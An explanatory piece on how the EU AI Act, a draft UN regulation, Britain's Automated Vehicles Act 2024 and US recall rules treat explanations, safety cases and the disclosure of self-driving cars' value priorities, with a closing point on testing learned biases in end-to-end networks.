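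The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes a right to an explanation in Article 86, but a pedestrian injured by a self-driving car can't use it to ask why the car didn't brake. The right covers decisions based on the high-risk systems listed in one annex to the Act, such as those for hiring or credit, and driving software isn't on that list. The Act also exempts products under the EU's vehicle-approval rules from nearly all its requirements. The European Commission must take the Act's technical requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Those requirements include record-keeping, so future rules may require cars to keep logs, but they don't include the right to an explanation.

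The draft United Nations regulation on automated driving systems, scheduled for a vote in June 2026, centers on a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. It also provides for audits of the manufacturer's safety management, recorded data and reports on incidents after the vehicles go into service. A manufacturer could explain its software's priorities in a safety case, but the draft does not separately require it to do so.

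Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and giving regulators false or misleading safety information is an offence. The Act leaves most of the detail to later regulations, including what evidence and records companies must supply. The government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. The Act does not rank one road user's interests above another's or require companies to publish a ranking.

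American recall rules require a company to describe a defect, though not to rank its values. Waymo's order of priorities became public through one of these descriptions. Outsiders can learn about a car's values this way only after something has gone wrong and somebody has noticed.

The German provision is the only one of these that ranks values, and it would be the hardest to check. Cars so rarely have to choose between lives that crash records can't show how they do it. An end-to-end network may swerve differently for a child than for an adult, even without an instruction to weigh people by age, because the human drivers it learned from did. An inspector with access to the network could test for this with pairs of scenes edited so that only the person in the road differs.
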